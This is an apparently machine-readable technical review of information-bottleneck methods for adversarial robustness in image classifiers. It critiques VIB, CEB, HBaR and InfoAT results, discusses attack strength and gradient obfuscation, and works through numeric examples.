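On CIFAR-10 the team used a PreActResNet-18 followed by a few fully connected layers, and trained it for 1,000 passes through the data with random crops and flips. They trained ten networks for each setting, along with undefended networks of the same design.

The first attack was a single run of PGD with 20 steps of 0.007, enough to cross the permitted range about twice. Some of the undefended networks scored higher than 45.8%, the figure Mądry and colleagues had reported for their adversarially trained network. These undefended networks had overfitted. Long training without regularisation had probably made them extremely confident, which leaves the cross-entropy loss with almost no gradient.

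This result weakens the CEB study's main claim, which rested on the same kind of comparison. If an undefended network can beat adversarial training under 20-step PGD, a CEB network doing the same is not evidence that compression works.

More restarts again lowered accuracy a lot. Korshunova and colleagues then ran three stronger attacks in sequence:

1. AutoPGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, on the cross-entropy loss, with 5 restarts of 100 steps.
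2. AutoPGD on the difference of logits ratio, with 5 restarts of 100 steps.
3. MultiTargeted, which aims at particular wrong classes and raises their logits relative to the correct one, with 10 restarts of 200 steps.

An image that survives all three attacks has withstood at least 3,000 steps, compared with 20 before. The second and third attacks also avoid the vanishing gradient of the cross-entropy loss.

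Every undefended network fell to 0% accuracy. The accuracy of the CEB networks varied widely between random seeds, and the best, with ρ = 2, reached 15.8%. For comparison, the 2018 adversarially trained network has 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Korshunova and colleagues plotted the loss of this best CEB network around several test images. The surface was flat across much of the permitted range, unlike the smooth slopes around images in adversarially trained networks. A flat surface gives PGD with the cross-entropy loss little gradient to follow.

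The experiment used a smaller network than the CEB study and no AutoAugment. Korshunova and colleagues also do not mention removing batch normalisation, which Fischer and Alemi had found harmful to robustness. The original networks might therefore have kept more than 15.8%, but the original evidence for their robustness came from an attack that the re-test had shown to be unreliable.

### From the average case to the worst case

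Even a perfectly trained bottleneck might not be robust, because both terms of the IB objective, I(Z;Y) and I(Z;X), are averages over images that occur in the data. Adversarial examples rarely occur there, so the objective barely constrains how the network represents them.

An example with a single pixel makes this concrete. Suppose cats have values from 100 to 110 and trucks from 150 to 160, both classes are equally common, and Z records only which side of a threshold the pixel falls on. Compare thresholds of 112 and 130:

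| Threshold | I(Z;Y) | I(Z;X) | IB objective | Cat values an attacker can push over the threshold with a budget of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 + β | 105 to 110 |
| 130 | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 + β | none |

The two thresholds score the same for every β, and both give perfect clean accuracy. With the first, an attacker can make the network mistake more than half of the cat values for trucks. Adversarial training would distinguish between the two thresholds, since moving a cat from 110 to 118 causes an error under the first.

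Noise in the representation does not close this gap. It forces the network to tolerate small changes in Z, but the attacker changes X, and the loss does not stop a small change in X from causing a large change in Z. Korshunova and colleagues cite similar work on β-VAEs, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. Cemgil and colleagues argued in 2020 that the β-VAE objective does not constrain the encoder away from the data, and that raising β is not enough without also forcing the encoder to be smooth.

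Ordinary testing has the same limitation as ordinary training. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who can search for it needs to find it only once.

### The two-feature toy problem

Because obfuscated gradients made the image results hard to interpret, Korshunova and colleagues also tested VIB on their two-feature toy task. The ideal bottleneck on this task keeps only the sign of x₁ and ignores x₂, whose sign matches the label only 90% of the time.

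In practice the VIB classifier used both features. Changing x₂ by 1 against the label was enough to cause errors.

A hand-made classifier shows how much damage this can do. Suppose it predicts the sign of x₁ + 5x₂. A point with label +1, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.5 has a score of 4.5. Lowering x₂ by 1 makes the score 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the prediction is wrong, although x₁ still gives the right answer. Over the whole distribution the accuracies are:

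| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after x₂ moves by 1 against the label |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₁ | 100% | 100% |
| Sign of x₁ + 5x₂ | 97.5% | 70% |

The paper's appendix describes a slightly different attack, which draws test points from the rare region where x₂ disagrees with the label. The hand-made classifier would score 75% under this attack, so the conclusion is the same.

Korshunova and colleagues could not say why VIB failed to find the ideal solution. They suggested the training algorithm, the approximation of the objective, or the conflict between the objective's two terms as possible causes. The approximation seems a plausible cause because VIB adds noise to its representation. When x₁ is close to zero, the noise can hide its sign, so x₂ provides useful extra evidence.

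They also tested VIB on Tsipras and colleagues' task, which has one strong feature and 100 weak ones. VIB was more robust than an ordinary linear classifier, but only when the noise was on at test time. This is odd if compression explains the robustness, since the ideal IB objective favours the fragile average of the weak features over the robust strong feature.

### What the re-test left undecided

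The re-test did not rule out that bottlenecks have some effect. Some CEB networks were clearly better than the undefended ones under the strongest attacks, and 15.8% is well above zero. Korshunova and colleagues called their results inconclusive on this point.

The variation between seeds has at least two possible explanations. CEB is difficult to train, and some starting weights may lead to networks that really are more robust. Alternatively, the attacks may have worked better on some networks than on others. All three attacks in the final set use gradients, which is a weakness when bad gradients are the suspected problem. A gradient-free attack such as Square Attack would have helped distinguish between the two explanations.

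The flat loss surfaces also suggest that CEB networks could be robust to perturbations much smaller than 8/255. For larger ones, Korshunova and colleagues proposed adding a curvature penalty or combining the bottleneck with adversarial training.

### Attacking a network that contains noise

Noise in the network makes a single gradient unreliable. Suppose the average gradient for one pixel is 0.2, and the noise adds random variation with a standard deviation of 1. A single gradient then has the right sign only 58% of the time. The average of 25 gradients has the right sign 84% of the time, and the average of 100 has the right sign 98% of the time.

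Attackers therefore average over the noise, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step they replace the usual gradient with

(1/T) · Σ ∇ₓL(f(x, zₜ), y),

where z₁ to z_T are fresh draws of the noise. The rest of PGD stays the same, but each step takes T times as much computation.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed how much this matters. They studied parametric noise injection, a defence that adds noise inside the network and learns how much to add. It had passed all five checks from the list above. They added it to an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked the network with 10-step PGD and 5 restarts:

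| Budget | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD averaged over 25 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise appeared to add 5 to 10 points. With averaged gradients, the noisy network did worse than the one without noise. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding this test to the checklist, but note that some cases could still go undetected.

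A noisy VIB network needs the same treatment. The VIB networks in the re-test averaged their predictions over 12 draws, and an attack that takes the gradient of this average already removes part of the noise. Korshunova and colleagues do not describe any further averaging, but it could not have changed the main MNIST result, because accuracy had already reached zero. Another option is to craft the attack with the network's noise switched off and then test it with the noise on. Carlini and colleagues found that gradient-free attacks do badly against randomized networks, so they are a poor substitute.

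Averaging would not have helped against Fischer and Alemi's CEB networks, which use no noise at test time. An attacker needs a better loss function and more restarts against these networks.

### The attacks used in other bottleneck papers

Several other papers report robust bottleneck classifiers, but few used attacks as strong as those in the re-test.

Zhai and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, trained one network to reduce I(X;Z) and a second to estimate it. "Adversarial" refers to this contest between the networks, not to training on adversarial examples. Alesiani, Yu and Yu (2021), in *Gated Information Bottleneck for Generalization in Sequential Environments*, used a trainable mask to switch off features the classifier does not need. Qian, Chen and Huang (2021), in *Learning Robust Variational Information Bottleneck with Reference*, trained VIB to match the outputs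 of an ordinary network on clean images.

| Paper | Datasets for attack tests | Attacks | Trained on attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and Zhang | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | FGSM, targeted FGSM, DeepFool | No |
| Alesiani and colleagues | MNIST | FGSM, 5-step PGD | No |
| Qian and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | FGSM, 40-step PGD | Yes, in the best versions |

Zhai and Zhang's other attack, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that alters the label by treating the network as roughly linear at each step. It also relies on gradients, so obfuscation can make the necessary change look larger than it is. Their baselines are also a problem, because dropout alone scored 46.5% under FGSM on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.05, compared with 41.8% for their method and 38.7% for VIB. On MNIST at 0.1, their method was far ahead with 72.1%, but dropout still beat VIB by 36.1% to 16.4%.

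The results from Qian and colleagues show why testing with FGSM alone is not enough. Their undefended MNIST network had 86.57% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3 but 0.36% under PGD. Plain VIB was more accurate than the undefended network under FGSM but less accurate under PGD. The versions that did well against both attacks had been trained on adversarial examples, so their results are little evidence of what a bottleneck can do alone.

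### A later attempt to repair VIB

Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, took the re-test as a reason to improve the method. Their version, CausalIB, adds noise to the features of a VIB network and penalises differences in how the output responds to different noise samples. The aim is to make the network rely on the content of an image and not its style. They tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with AlexNet, an older and simpler network:

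| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 88.06% | 30.48% | 0.12% | 0.0% |
| VIB | 91.93% | 41.89% | 22.81% | 18.60% |
| CausalIB | 91.76% | 54.11% | 35.89% | 28.70% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 85.39% | 65.91% | 61.20% | not reported |

The VIB score under AutoAttack is close to the 15.8% that the best CEB network scored in the re-test. Together, the two results suggest that a bottleneck might provide some robustness at 8/255, though much less than adversarial training.

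Even these scores may be unreliable. The 61.20% for an adversarially trained AlexNet seems too high, since the much larger network of Mądry and colleagues scored 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The PGD attack in the re-test may therefore have been weak. Hua and colleagues list four checks for gradient obfuscation, but two of them test the same thing, whether PGD does more damage than FGSM. None averages gradients over the noise, which is the obvious test for a method that relies on noise.

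One of their own results also matches a warning sign, because FGSM without access to the network was slightly more effective against VIB than FGSM with access, leaving 39.40% accuracy compared with 41.89%. PGD was almost equally effective against VIB with and without access, whereas for the 2018 adversarially trained network the attack without access was much weaker.

Later work still builds on VIB's reputation. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that its method inherits VIB's robustness, then tests this with attacks on images. *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication* (2024) argues that a bottleneck near the end of a deep network should protect it better than one near the start, because more layers come before it to filter out irrelevant detail. This may hold for irrelevant detail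 in general, but an attacker chooses the perturbation to survive the filtering.

### Automated checks

Newer tools run some of these checks automatically. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a toolkit with more than 50 attacks that screens a network before running the computationally intensive ones. The screening estimates robustness from how well the network's internal features separate the classes, which is about 30 times faster than running an attack. It also looks for gradient obfuscation using the first-order stationarity condition, which measures how close an attack has come to a point where no small permitted change would raise the loss.

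In tests on networks from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 92% of the configurations that the toolkit flagged for obfuscation had it. That figure does not measure how many obfuscated networks the toolkit missed. Bottleneck networks could be a hard case, because a perfectly flat loss surface also meets the stationarity condition. An attack that never found a direction to move in would then appear to have finished its search.

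Adversarially trained networks also need checking for obfuscated gradients. Talluri cites a 2025 study in which Li and colleagues found that TRADES can produce them with some choices of batch size, learning rate and β. For defences that use random noise, Talluri recommends a standard test with at least 50 draws.

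## The HSIC bottleneck, with and without adversarial training

VIB and CEB train a network on bounds for mutual information. Another approach replaces mutual information with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence that a program can compute directly from a batch of images. In *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021) added HSIC terms to the training loss and called the method HBaR (HSIC-Bottleneck-as-Regularizer). When combined with adversarial training, HBaR raised accuracy under AutoAttack by an average of 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the evidence for its robustness without adversarial training is weak.

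### Why replace mutual information?

*The HSIC Bottleneck* (Ma, Lewis and Kleijn, 2019) describes several problems with mutual information. If pixel values are continuous and the network contains no noise, I(X;Z) is infinite. Sorting the values into bins makes it finite but dependent on the bin size. Adding noise and computing a bound, as VIB does, avoids both problems, but a tighter bound does not always give a better network.

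Gretton and colleagues introduced HSIC in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (2005). HSIC builds on covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. Zero covariance does not prove independence. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its covariance with x² is zero, although x completely determines x². *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (Greenfeld and Shalit, 2019) cites a stronger test, in which X and Z are independent if s(X) and t(Z) have zero covariance for all bounded continuous functions s and t.

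Nobody can check every pair of functions, so HSIC uses kernels to cover a large family of them at once. A kernel gives a similarity score for two points. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, x′) = exp( −‖x − x′‖² / 2σ² ),

which is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for points much further apart than the width σ. With a kernel k for images and a kernel l for representations,

HSIC(X,Z) = E[ k(X,X′) · l(Z,Z′) ] + E[ k(X,X′) ] · E[ l(Z,Z′) ] − 2 · E[ E′[k(X,X′)] · E′[l(Z,Z′)] ].

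Here X′ is a second image, drawn independently, Z′ is its representation, and E′ averages over the second image only. With Gaussian kernels, HSIC is zero exactly when X and Z are independent. Ma and colleagues note the drawback that HSIC has no interpretation in bits.

### HSIC for four images

For a batch of m images, the usual estimate is

HSIC ≈ tr(K H L H) / (m − 1)².

K and L are m × m tables of kernel values for every pair of images, and H centres them by subtracting each table's row and column means and adding back its overall mean. One then multiplies the two centred tables entry by entry and adds up the products. The estimate's bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m, and *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) also describes an unbiased version.

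Take four images of two pixels each: (0,0), (0,2), (2,0) and (2,2). The first pixel determines the label and the second is irrelevant. Let Z keep only the first pixel, and set σ = 1. Every image then has the same four comparisons:

| Compared with | k for X | Centred | l for Z | Centred | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 1 | 0.678 | 1 | 0.432 | 0.293 |
| The image with the same first pixel | 0.135 | −0.187 | 1 | 0.432 | −0.081 |
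| The image with the same second pixel | 0.135 | −0.187 | 0.135 | −0.432 | 0.081 |
| The image that differs in both | 0.018 | −0.304 | 0.135 | −0.432 | 0.131 |

The products add up to 0.424 per image, or 1.698 for all four. Dividing by (4 − 1)² = 9 gives an HSIC of 0.189. The next table lists HSIC values for other representations, calculated the same way. The kernel for labels is 1 when two labels match and 0 otherwise.

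| Representation Z | HSIC(X,Z) | HSIC(Y,Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pixels | 0.276 | 0.218 |
| First pixel | 0.189 | 0.384 |
| Second pixel | 0.189 | 0 |
| A constant | 0 | 0 |

A bottleneck should have a low value in the middle column and a high one in the last, so keeping only the first pixel is best. Dropping the irrelevant pixel also raises the HSIC with the label, whereas the mutual information with the label would be 1 bit either way.

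### The HBaR loss and its cost

Ma and colleagues had trained networks one layer at a time with HSIC alone. Wang and colleagues kept the ordinary loss L and added two HSIC terms for each of the network's M layers:

minimise L + λₓ · Σⱼ HSIC(X, Zⱼ) − λᵧ · Σⱼ HSIC(Y, Zⱼ)

Zⱼ is the output of layer j. The first sum penalises dependence on the image, and the second rewards dependence on the label. Each update works as follows:

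1. Take a batch of images and run it through the network, keeping the output of every layer.
2. Compute the kernel tables for the images, the labels and each layer.
3. Compute the HSIC terms and add them to the ordinary loss.
4. Compute the gradient of the total through all layers and update the weights.

For adversarial training, L becomes the loss on attacked images, but the HSIC terms still use the unaltered ones.

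Comparing every pair of samples in a batch of m takes about m²·d operations for a layer with d values. The largest layers of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 have 65,536 values, so with a batch of 128 each needs about 1.1 billion multiplications. A forward pass for the same batch takes about 71 billion, so one such layer adds about 1.5%. Doubling the batch size doubles the computation for the forward pass but quadruples it for the comparisons. *Linear cost mutual information estimation and independence test* (2025) proposes an alternative to HSIC whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of samples, but it would save little at normal batch sizes. Even with several penalised layers, HBaR needs far less computation than ten-step PGD training.

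The experiments seem to use a different estimator from the one above. Wang and colleagues report HSIC values of up to 56, while the plain estimate with Gaussian kernels cannot be much above 1. Ma and colleagues used a normalised version, which multiplies each centred table by the inverse of a slightly adjusted copy of itself. With ten classes, the normalised HSIC between a layer and the label cannot exceed 9, and the highest value Wang and colleagues report for that pair is 9.00. Computing the inverse takes time proportional to m³, which is only a few million operations for a batch of 128.

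### Does HSIC limit the damage an attacker can do?

Wang and colleagues present a theorem that links HSIC to robustness. Let h be a network with a single output, Z one of its layers, and d the number of input values. Suppose the input values are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ². Then for every perturbation δ that changes no value by more than r,

E| h(X + δ) − h(X) | ≤ r · d · C(r) · HSIC(X,Z) + o(r).

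The factor C(r) depends on σ, on limits on the size of the functions involved, and on r. The term o(r) becomes negligible compared with r as r shrinks. The proof has four main steps:

1. HSIC is at least as large as the covariance between any permitted function of X and any permitted function of Z.
2. One pixel is a function of X, and the network's output is a function of Z. HSIC therefore limits the covariance between the pixel and the output.
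3. For normally distributed inputs, that covariance equals σ² times the average slope of the output with respect to the pixel. This is Stein's identity.
4. A small perturbation changes the output by at most r times the sum of the absolute slopes.

A real attacker chooses a different δ for each image, but the theorem fixes one δ before averaging over images. This is a minor problem because step 4 holds for each image separately, so it would also cover such an attacker.

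The serious problem is between steps 3 and 4. Stein's identity gives the average slope, but step 4 requires the average absolute slope, and the proof substitutes the first for the second. For h(x) = |x|, the slope is −1 below zero and +1 above it, so the average slope is 0 and the average absolute slope is 1. Without this substitution, the proof limits only the average signed change under one fixed perturbation, where increases on some images can cancel decreases on others.

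Step 1 has a problem too. It holds only for functions that are smooth on the scale of the kernel, but the proof applies it to all bounded continuous functions. A small example shows why this matters. Let X be a single standard normal input and let the network output Z = sin(ωX), which oscillates faster as ω grows. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1 for X and a linear kernel for Z, the exact values are:

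| ω | HSIC(X,Z) | Average absolute slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 0.00007 | 3.18 |

HSIC falls by a factor of about 1,400 while the output becomes more than four times as sensitive. The output can therefore still change rapidly over short distances when HSIC is low, and an attacker exploits these changes.

Even if the proof were correct, the theorem would guarantee little for photographs. It assumes that pixels are independent and normally distributed, which they are not, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption limits the result. The factor r·d is about 96 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and C(r) grows without limit as r shrinks. The theorem also bounds only an average, so the output could still change a lot on some images.

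Later papers have reused the theorem. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression*, use it to derive a guarantee for their own method and keep the assumption of normal inputs. Miklautz, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *H-SPLID*, extend it to many classes and explicitly let the perturbation depend on the image. They also correctly use the square root of HSIC in step 1, since a covariance of 0.1 guarantees only that HSIC is at least 0.01. But their version makes the same assumption about kernels, so the sine example is a problem for it too, and the case for HBaR still depends on experiments.

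### HBaR without adversarial training

On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with HBaR and compared it with ordinary training, VIB and two earlier HSIC methods. Clean accuracy was 95.27% for HBaR, 95.32% for ordinary training and 92.35% for VIB. Greenfeld and Shalit's HSIC method, which makes the network's errors independent of the image, reached 92.93%, while the layer-by-layer HSIC method of Ma and colleagues reached only 59.18%. HBaR was the most robust of the five in almost every test, including AutoAttack at several budgets, though the AutoAttack results are given only as plotted curves.

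The ablation gives exact figures for 20-step PGD at 8/255. HSIC is measured at the last hidden layer.

| Training loss | HSIC with image | HSIC with label | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 3.45 | 4.76 | 95.32% | 8.57% |
| Ordinary loss and image penalty | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.03% | 10.10% |
| Ordinary loss and label reward | 43.71 | 8.93 | 95.50% | 1.90% |
| Both HSIC terms, no ordinary loss | 44.37 | 8.72 | 19.30% | 8.58% |
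| HBaR (all three) | 6.07 | 8.30 | 95.35% | 34.85% |

When the image penalty is used alone, the network's output stops depending on the image and its accuracy falls to chance. The label reward alone produces an accurate network that is easy to attack. Only the full loss combines high clean accuracy with some resistance to PGD.

There are good reasons to doubt the 34.85%. An undefended network normally scores zero under PGD at this budget, so the 8.57% in the first row suggests that the attack missed some adversarial examples. The 2021 re-test of VIB and CEB had found the same problem on a larger scale. The score also depends heavily on the weight of the image penalty:

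| λₓ | HSIC with image | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 30.12 | 95.45% | 5.23% |
| 0.005 | 11.56 | 95.44% | 23.73% |
| 0.006 | 6.07 | 95.35% | 34.85% |
| 0.007 | 4.81 | 95.13% | 15.80% |
| 0.008 | 4.44 | 95.13% | 8.43% |

Accuracy under attack drops by three-quarters between the third row and the last, from 34.85% to 8.43%, while HSIC with the image also falls and clean accuracy stays almost the same. That shouldn't happen if lower dependence on the image made the network robust. The ordinary network has an even lower HSIC with the image, at 3.45. Wang and colleagues argue that robustness also needs a high HSIC with the label, which would explain the ordinary network's weakness. It doesn't explain the drop between the third row and the last, because HSIC with the label barely changes there, from 8.30 to 8.21.

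HBaR does worse on MNIST. With a small network and ε = 0.3, it reached 98.90% clean accuracy but only 8.33% under 40-step PGD, less than a classifier would get by always guessing the same digit. Wang and colleagues describe the robustness gained without adversarial training as modest.

### HBaR added to adversarial training

Wang and colleagues then added the HSIC terms to PGD training, TRADES and MART. MART is a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to images the network misclassifies even before an attack. They trained each combination five times.

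The table gives averages without and then with HBaR, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets. The last column divides the AutoAttack gain by the expected standard deviation of the difference between a single run of each method. "WRN" stands for WideResNet-28-10.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | AutoAttack gain | Gain ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
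| MNIST, LeNet | PGD | 98.40% / 98.66% | 86.62% / 91.57% | 4.95 | 24 |
| MNIST, LeNet | TRADES | 97.64% / 97.64% | 89.66% / 89.99% | 0.33 | 1.9 |
| MNIST, LeNet | MART | 98.29% / 98.23% | 88.36% / 89.99% | 1.63 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 84.71% / 85.73% | 43.42% / 44.46% | 1.04 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 84.07% / 84.10% | 49.38% / 49.43% | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | MART | 82.15% / 82.44% | 47.97% / 48.21% | 0.24 | 1.3 |
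| CIFAR-10, WRN | PGD | 86.63% / 87.91% | 47.25% / 47.60% | 0.35 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN | TRADES | 85.66% / 85.61% | 52.71% / 53.53% | 0.82 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN | MART | 85.94% / 85.52% | 45.48% / 46.99% | 1.51 | 8.9 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN | PGD | 59.91% / 63.84% | 20.91% / 21.61% | 0.70 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN | TRADES | 60.29% / 60.55% | 26.91% / 27.46% | 0.55 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN | MART | 58.42% / 58.93% | 25.09% / 25.21% | 0.12 | 0.6 |

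All 12 gains are positive, and seven are more than twice the spread. Most of the others are probably real too, because averages over five runs are more precise than single runs. The exceptions are TRADES with ResNet-18 and MART on CIFAR-100, where the gain is smaller than the spread. HBaR also raised clean accuracy by 1.0 to 3.9 points when added to PGD training on the two CIFAR datasets, which is unusual for a method that also improves robustness. With TRADES and MART, clean accuracy changed by about half a point or less.

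The 1.04-point gain under AutoAttack from adding HBaR to PGD training with ResNet-18 is probably overstated. The strongest attack tested, PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss, lowered accuracy below the AutoAttack score in both cases, to 41.17% without HBaR and 41.80% with it, a gain of 0.63 points.

The baselines are a bigger concern. Wang and colleagues used the final networks, without early stopping, so robust accuracy may already have passed its peak. MART shows signs of this, scoring 45.48% with the WideResNet but 47.97% with the much smaller ResNet-18. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) trained a somewhat larger WideResNet-34-10 with MART and measured 49.11%, 2 points above MART with HBaR. The same study's scores for PGD training and TRADES, 46.26% and 51.75%, are about a point below those of Wang and colleagues,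 so both baselines look reasonable for their time.

HBaR's benefit may come partly from reducing overfitting, which simpler methods do more effectively. In Pan and Yao's later benchmark, weight averaging added about 6 points to the AutoAttack score of a PGD-trained ResNet-18, whereas HBaR added about 1 point to the same kind of network. Wang and colleagues did not combine HBaR with weight averaging or early stopping, so it is unclear whether it would still provide its small gain alongside them.

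### Which HSIC term helps?

Wang and colleagues also removed each HSIC term during adversarial training. The MNIST baseline in this ablation is PGD training. The caption names TRADES, but the first row matches the PGD result exactly.

| HSIC terms | MNIST with PGD, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 WRN with TRADES, clean | CIFAR-10 WRN with TRADES, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.62% | 85.66% | 52.71% |
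| Image penalty only | 90.95% | 80.19% | 45.33% |
| Label reward only | 88.21% | 84.74% | 51.50% |
| Both | 91.57% | 85.61% | 53.53% |

On MNIST, the image penalty provides most of the gain, as the bottleneck argument predicts. On CIFAR-10, each term alone lowers robust accuracy, but the two together raise it. Wang and colleagues tried three other pairs of nonzero weights. Two had both weights five to ten times as large, and the third only halved the weight on the image penalty. Robust accuracy with these pairs was between 52.66% and 53.40%, so the gain over plain TRADES ranges from zero to 0.8 points.

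The drop of 7.4 points from the image penalty alone is surprisingly large, because the penalty's weight on CIFAR-10 with TRADES is only 0.0001, compared with 0.006 when HBaR trains without attacks. If the normalised HSIC was used with a batch of 128, the penalty can add at most 0.013 to the loss for each layer. Wang and colleagues do not report the spread between runs for this ablation, so an unlucky run could partly explain the drop.

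### Later tests of the HSIC bottleneck

*IB-RAR* (2023), one of several later developments of the idea, also uses an information bottleneck as a regulariser. Two other studies, neither using adversarial training, tested the HSIC bottleneck itself against newer methods.

Yu and colleagues applied the HSIC bottleneck to regression, where a network predicts a number instead of a class. Their own method takes the logarithm of each of the three terms in HSIC, which turns it into a form of mutual information measured in bits. When networks estimated people's ages from photographs, the typical error under a 5-step PGD attack was 12.8 years for the HSIC bottleneck, 13.2 for VIB and 12.1 for the new method. These differences are small and the attack is weak. The comparison also has no undefended network, so it does not show how much any of the methods helped.

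The H-SPLID study is closer to the original claim. Miklautz and colleagues, two of whom had worked on HBaR, trained ResNet-18 networks to recognise bears, elephants, giraffes and zebras in photographs. Their new method divides the last layer into features that matter for the label and features that do not, and the classifier uses only the first group. An HSIC penalty reduces the dependence between that group and the image. The table gives accuracy when an attacker may change the whole image:

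| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.1% | 45.5% | 20.9% |
| HBaR | 97.1% | 50.4% | 25.2% |
| Weight decay | 94.3% | 53.5% | 29.3% |
| H-SPLID | 97.9% | 60.4% | 48.8% |

HBaR was 4 to 5 points more robust than ordinary training, which is better evidence for it than the PGD results from 2021. But weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, improved robustness even more, though it lowered clean accuracy. The perturbation budgets were also at most a quarter of the usual 8/255.

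H-SPLID's lead is much larger, and its HSIC terms appear to contribute. Under PGD at 2/255, accuracy was 35.29% with the ordinary loss, 45.87% with the HSIC terms added, 44.12% with only the terms that separate the features, and 58.44% with all the terms. However, Miklautz and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack intended for randomised defences, which leaves out the gradient-free Square Attack, so gradient obfuscation could account for some of the improvement.

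## Bottleneck terms inside the adversarial training loss: InfoAT and IB-RAR

HBaR gives its HSIC terms the same weight for every image and computes them on unaltered images only. InfoAT, from 2022, uses an information estimate to choose which images adversarial training concentrates on, and adds a separate term for attacked images. IB-RAR, from 2023, is closer to HBaR but penalises only some layers and switches off part of one of those layers. Both papers report gains of 3 to 4 points on CIFAR-10. InfoAT's gain over TRADES almost disappears under AutoAttack, and IB-RAR reports no AutoAttack results.

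### InfoAT's loss

Ordinary adversarial training gives every image equal weight, although some are much easier to attack than others. In *InfoAT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that training should give more weight to the vulnerable images, and that mutual information can identify them. In a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, they found that images with high mutual information were more likely to be misclassified under 10-step PGD, and that smaller perturbations were enough to change the model's prediction. Their explanation is that a representation that keeps more of the image also keeps more redundant and fragile detail.

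For each training image, their ideal loss is

minimise L(x′, y) + λ · I(x; z) · D − β · I(x′; z′).

- x′ is the attacked version of image x, and z and z′ are the representations of the two.
- L is the cross-entropy loss.
- D is 1 if the attack changes the network's prediction and 0 otherwise.
- λ and β are weights.

Training cannot use this loss directly, because the information in a single image is intractable and D has no useful gradient. Xu and colleagues therefore replace each information term with the entropy H of the predicted class probabilities p, and D with the squared distance between two predictions:

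minimise L(x′, y) + λ · H(p(x)) · ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖² − β · H(p(x′))

They set λ to 2.5 and β to 0.2. Each update works as follows:

1. Compute the prediction p(x) for the unaltered image, and its entropy.
2. Start the attack from a random point within the budget of 8/255.
3. Take ten PGD steps of 2/255 that raise L(x′, y) + λ · H(p(x)) · ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖².
4. Compute the full loss and take one gradient step on the weights.

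The entropy H(p(x)) is constant during the attack. If it is high, the attack gives more weight to changing the prediction in any direction and less to lowering the probability of the correct class. Like TRADES, the method runs both versions of the image through the network for the weight update, so it takes about as much computation.

### Entropy for a confident and an unsure prediction

Suppose the network gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.99 for "cat" and 0.01 for "dog". The entropy is

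−0.99 · ln(0.99) − 0.01 · ln(0.01) ≈ 0.056 nats.

If it gives 0.5 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.2 for "deer", the entropy is 1.030 nats. Now let an attack move 0.2 of the probability from "cat" to "dog" in both cases. The squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 each time, but the penalties differ:

| Prediction | Entropy | Penalty, 2.5 · H · 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.056 | 0.011 |
| Unsure | 1.030 | 0.206 |

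The penalty for the same shift is about 18 times as large when the prediction is uncertain. However, the weight does not depend on whether the prediction is correct. A prediction of 0.99 for "dog" and 0.01 for "cat" on the cat image also has an entropy of 0.056, so the penalty gives almost no weight to an image that the network already misclassifies. MART's weight, which is 1 minus the probability of the correct class, would be 0.99 for that image.

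### Is this entropy a measure of mutual information?

Xu and colleagues justify the substitution in four steps, where ỹ is the network's prediction:

1. The prediction depends on the image only through z, so I(x; z) ≥ I(x; ỹ).
2. By definition, I(x; ỹ) = H(ỹ) − H(ỹ|x).
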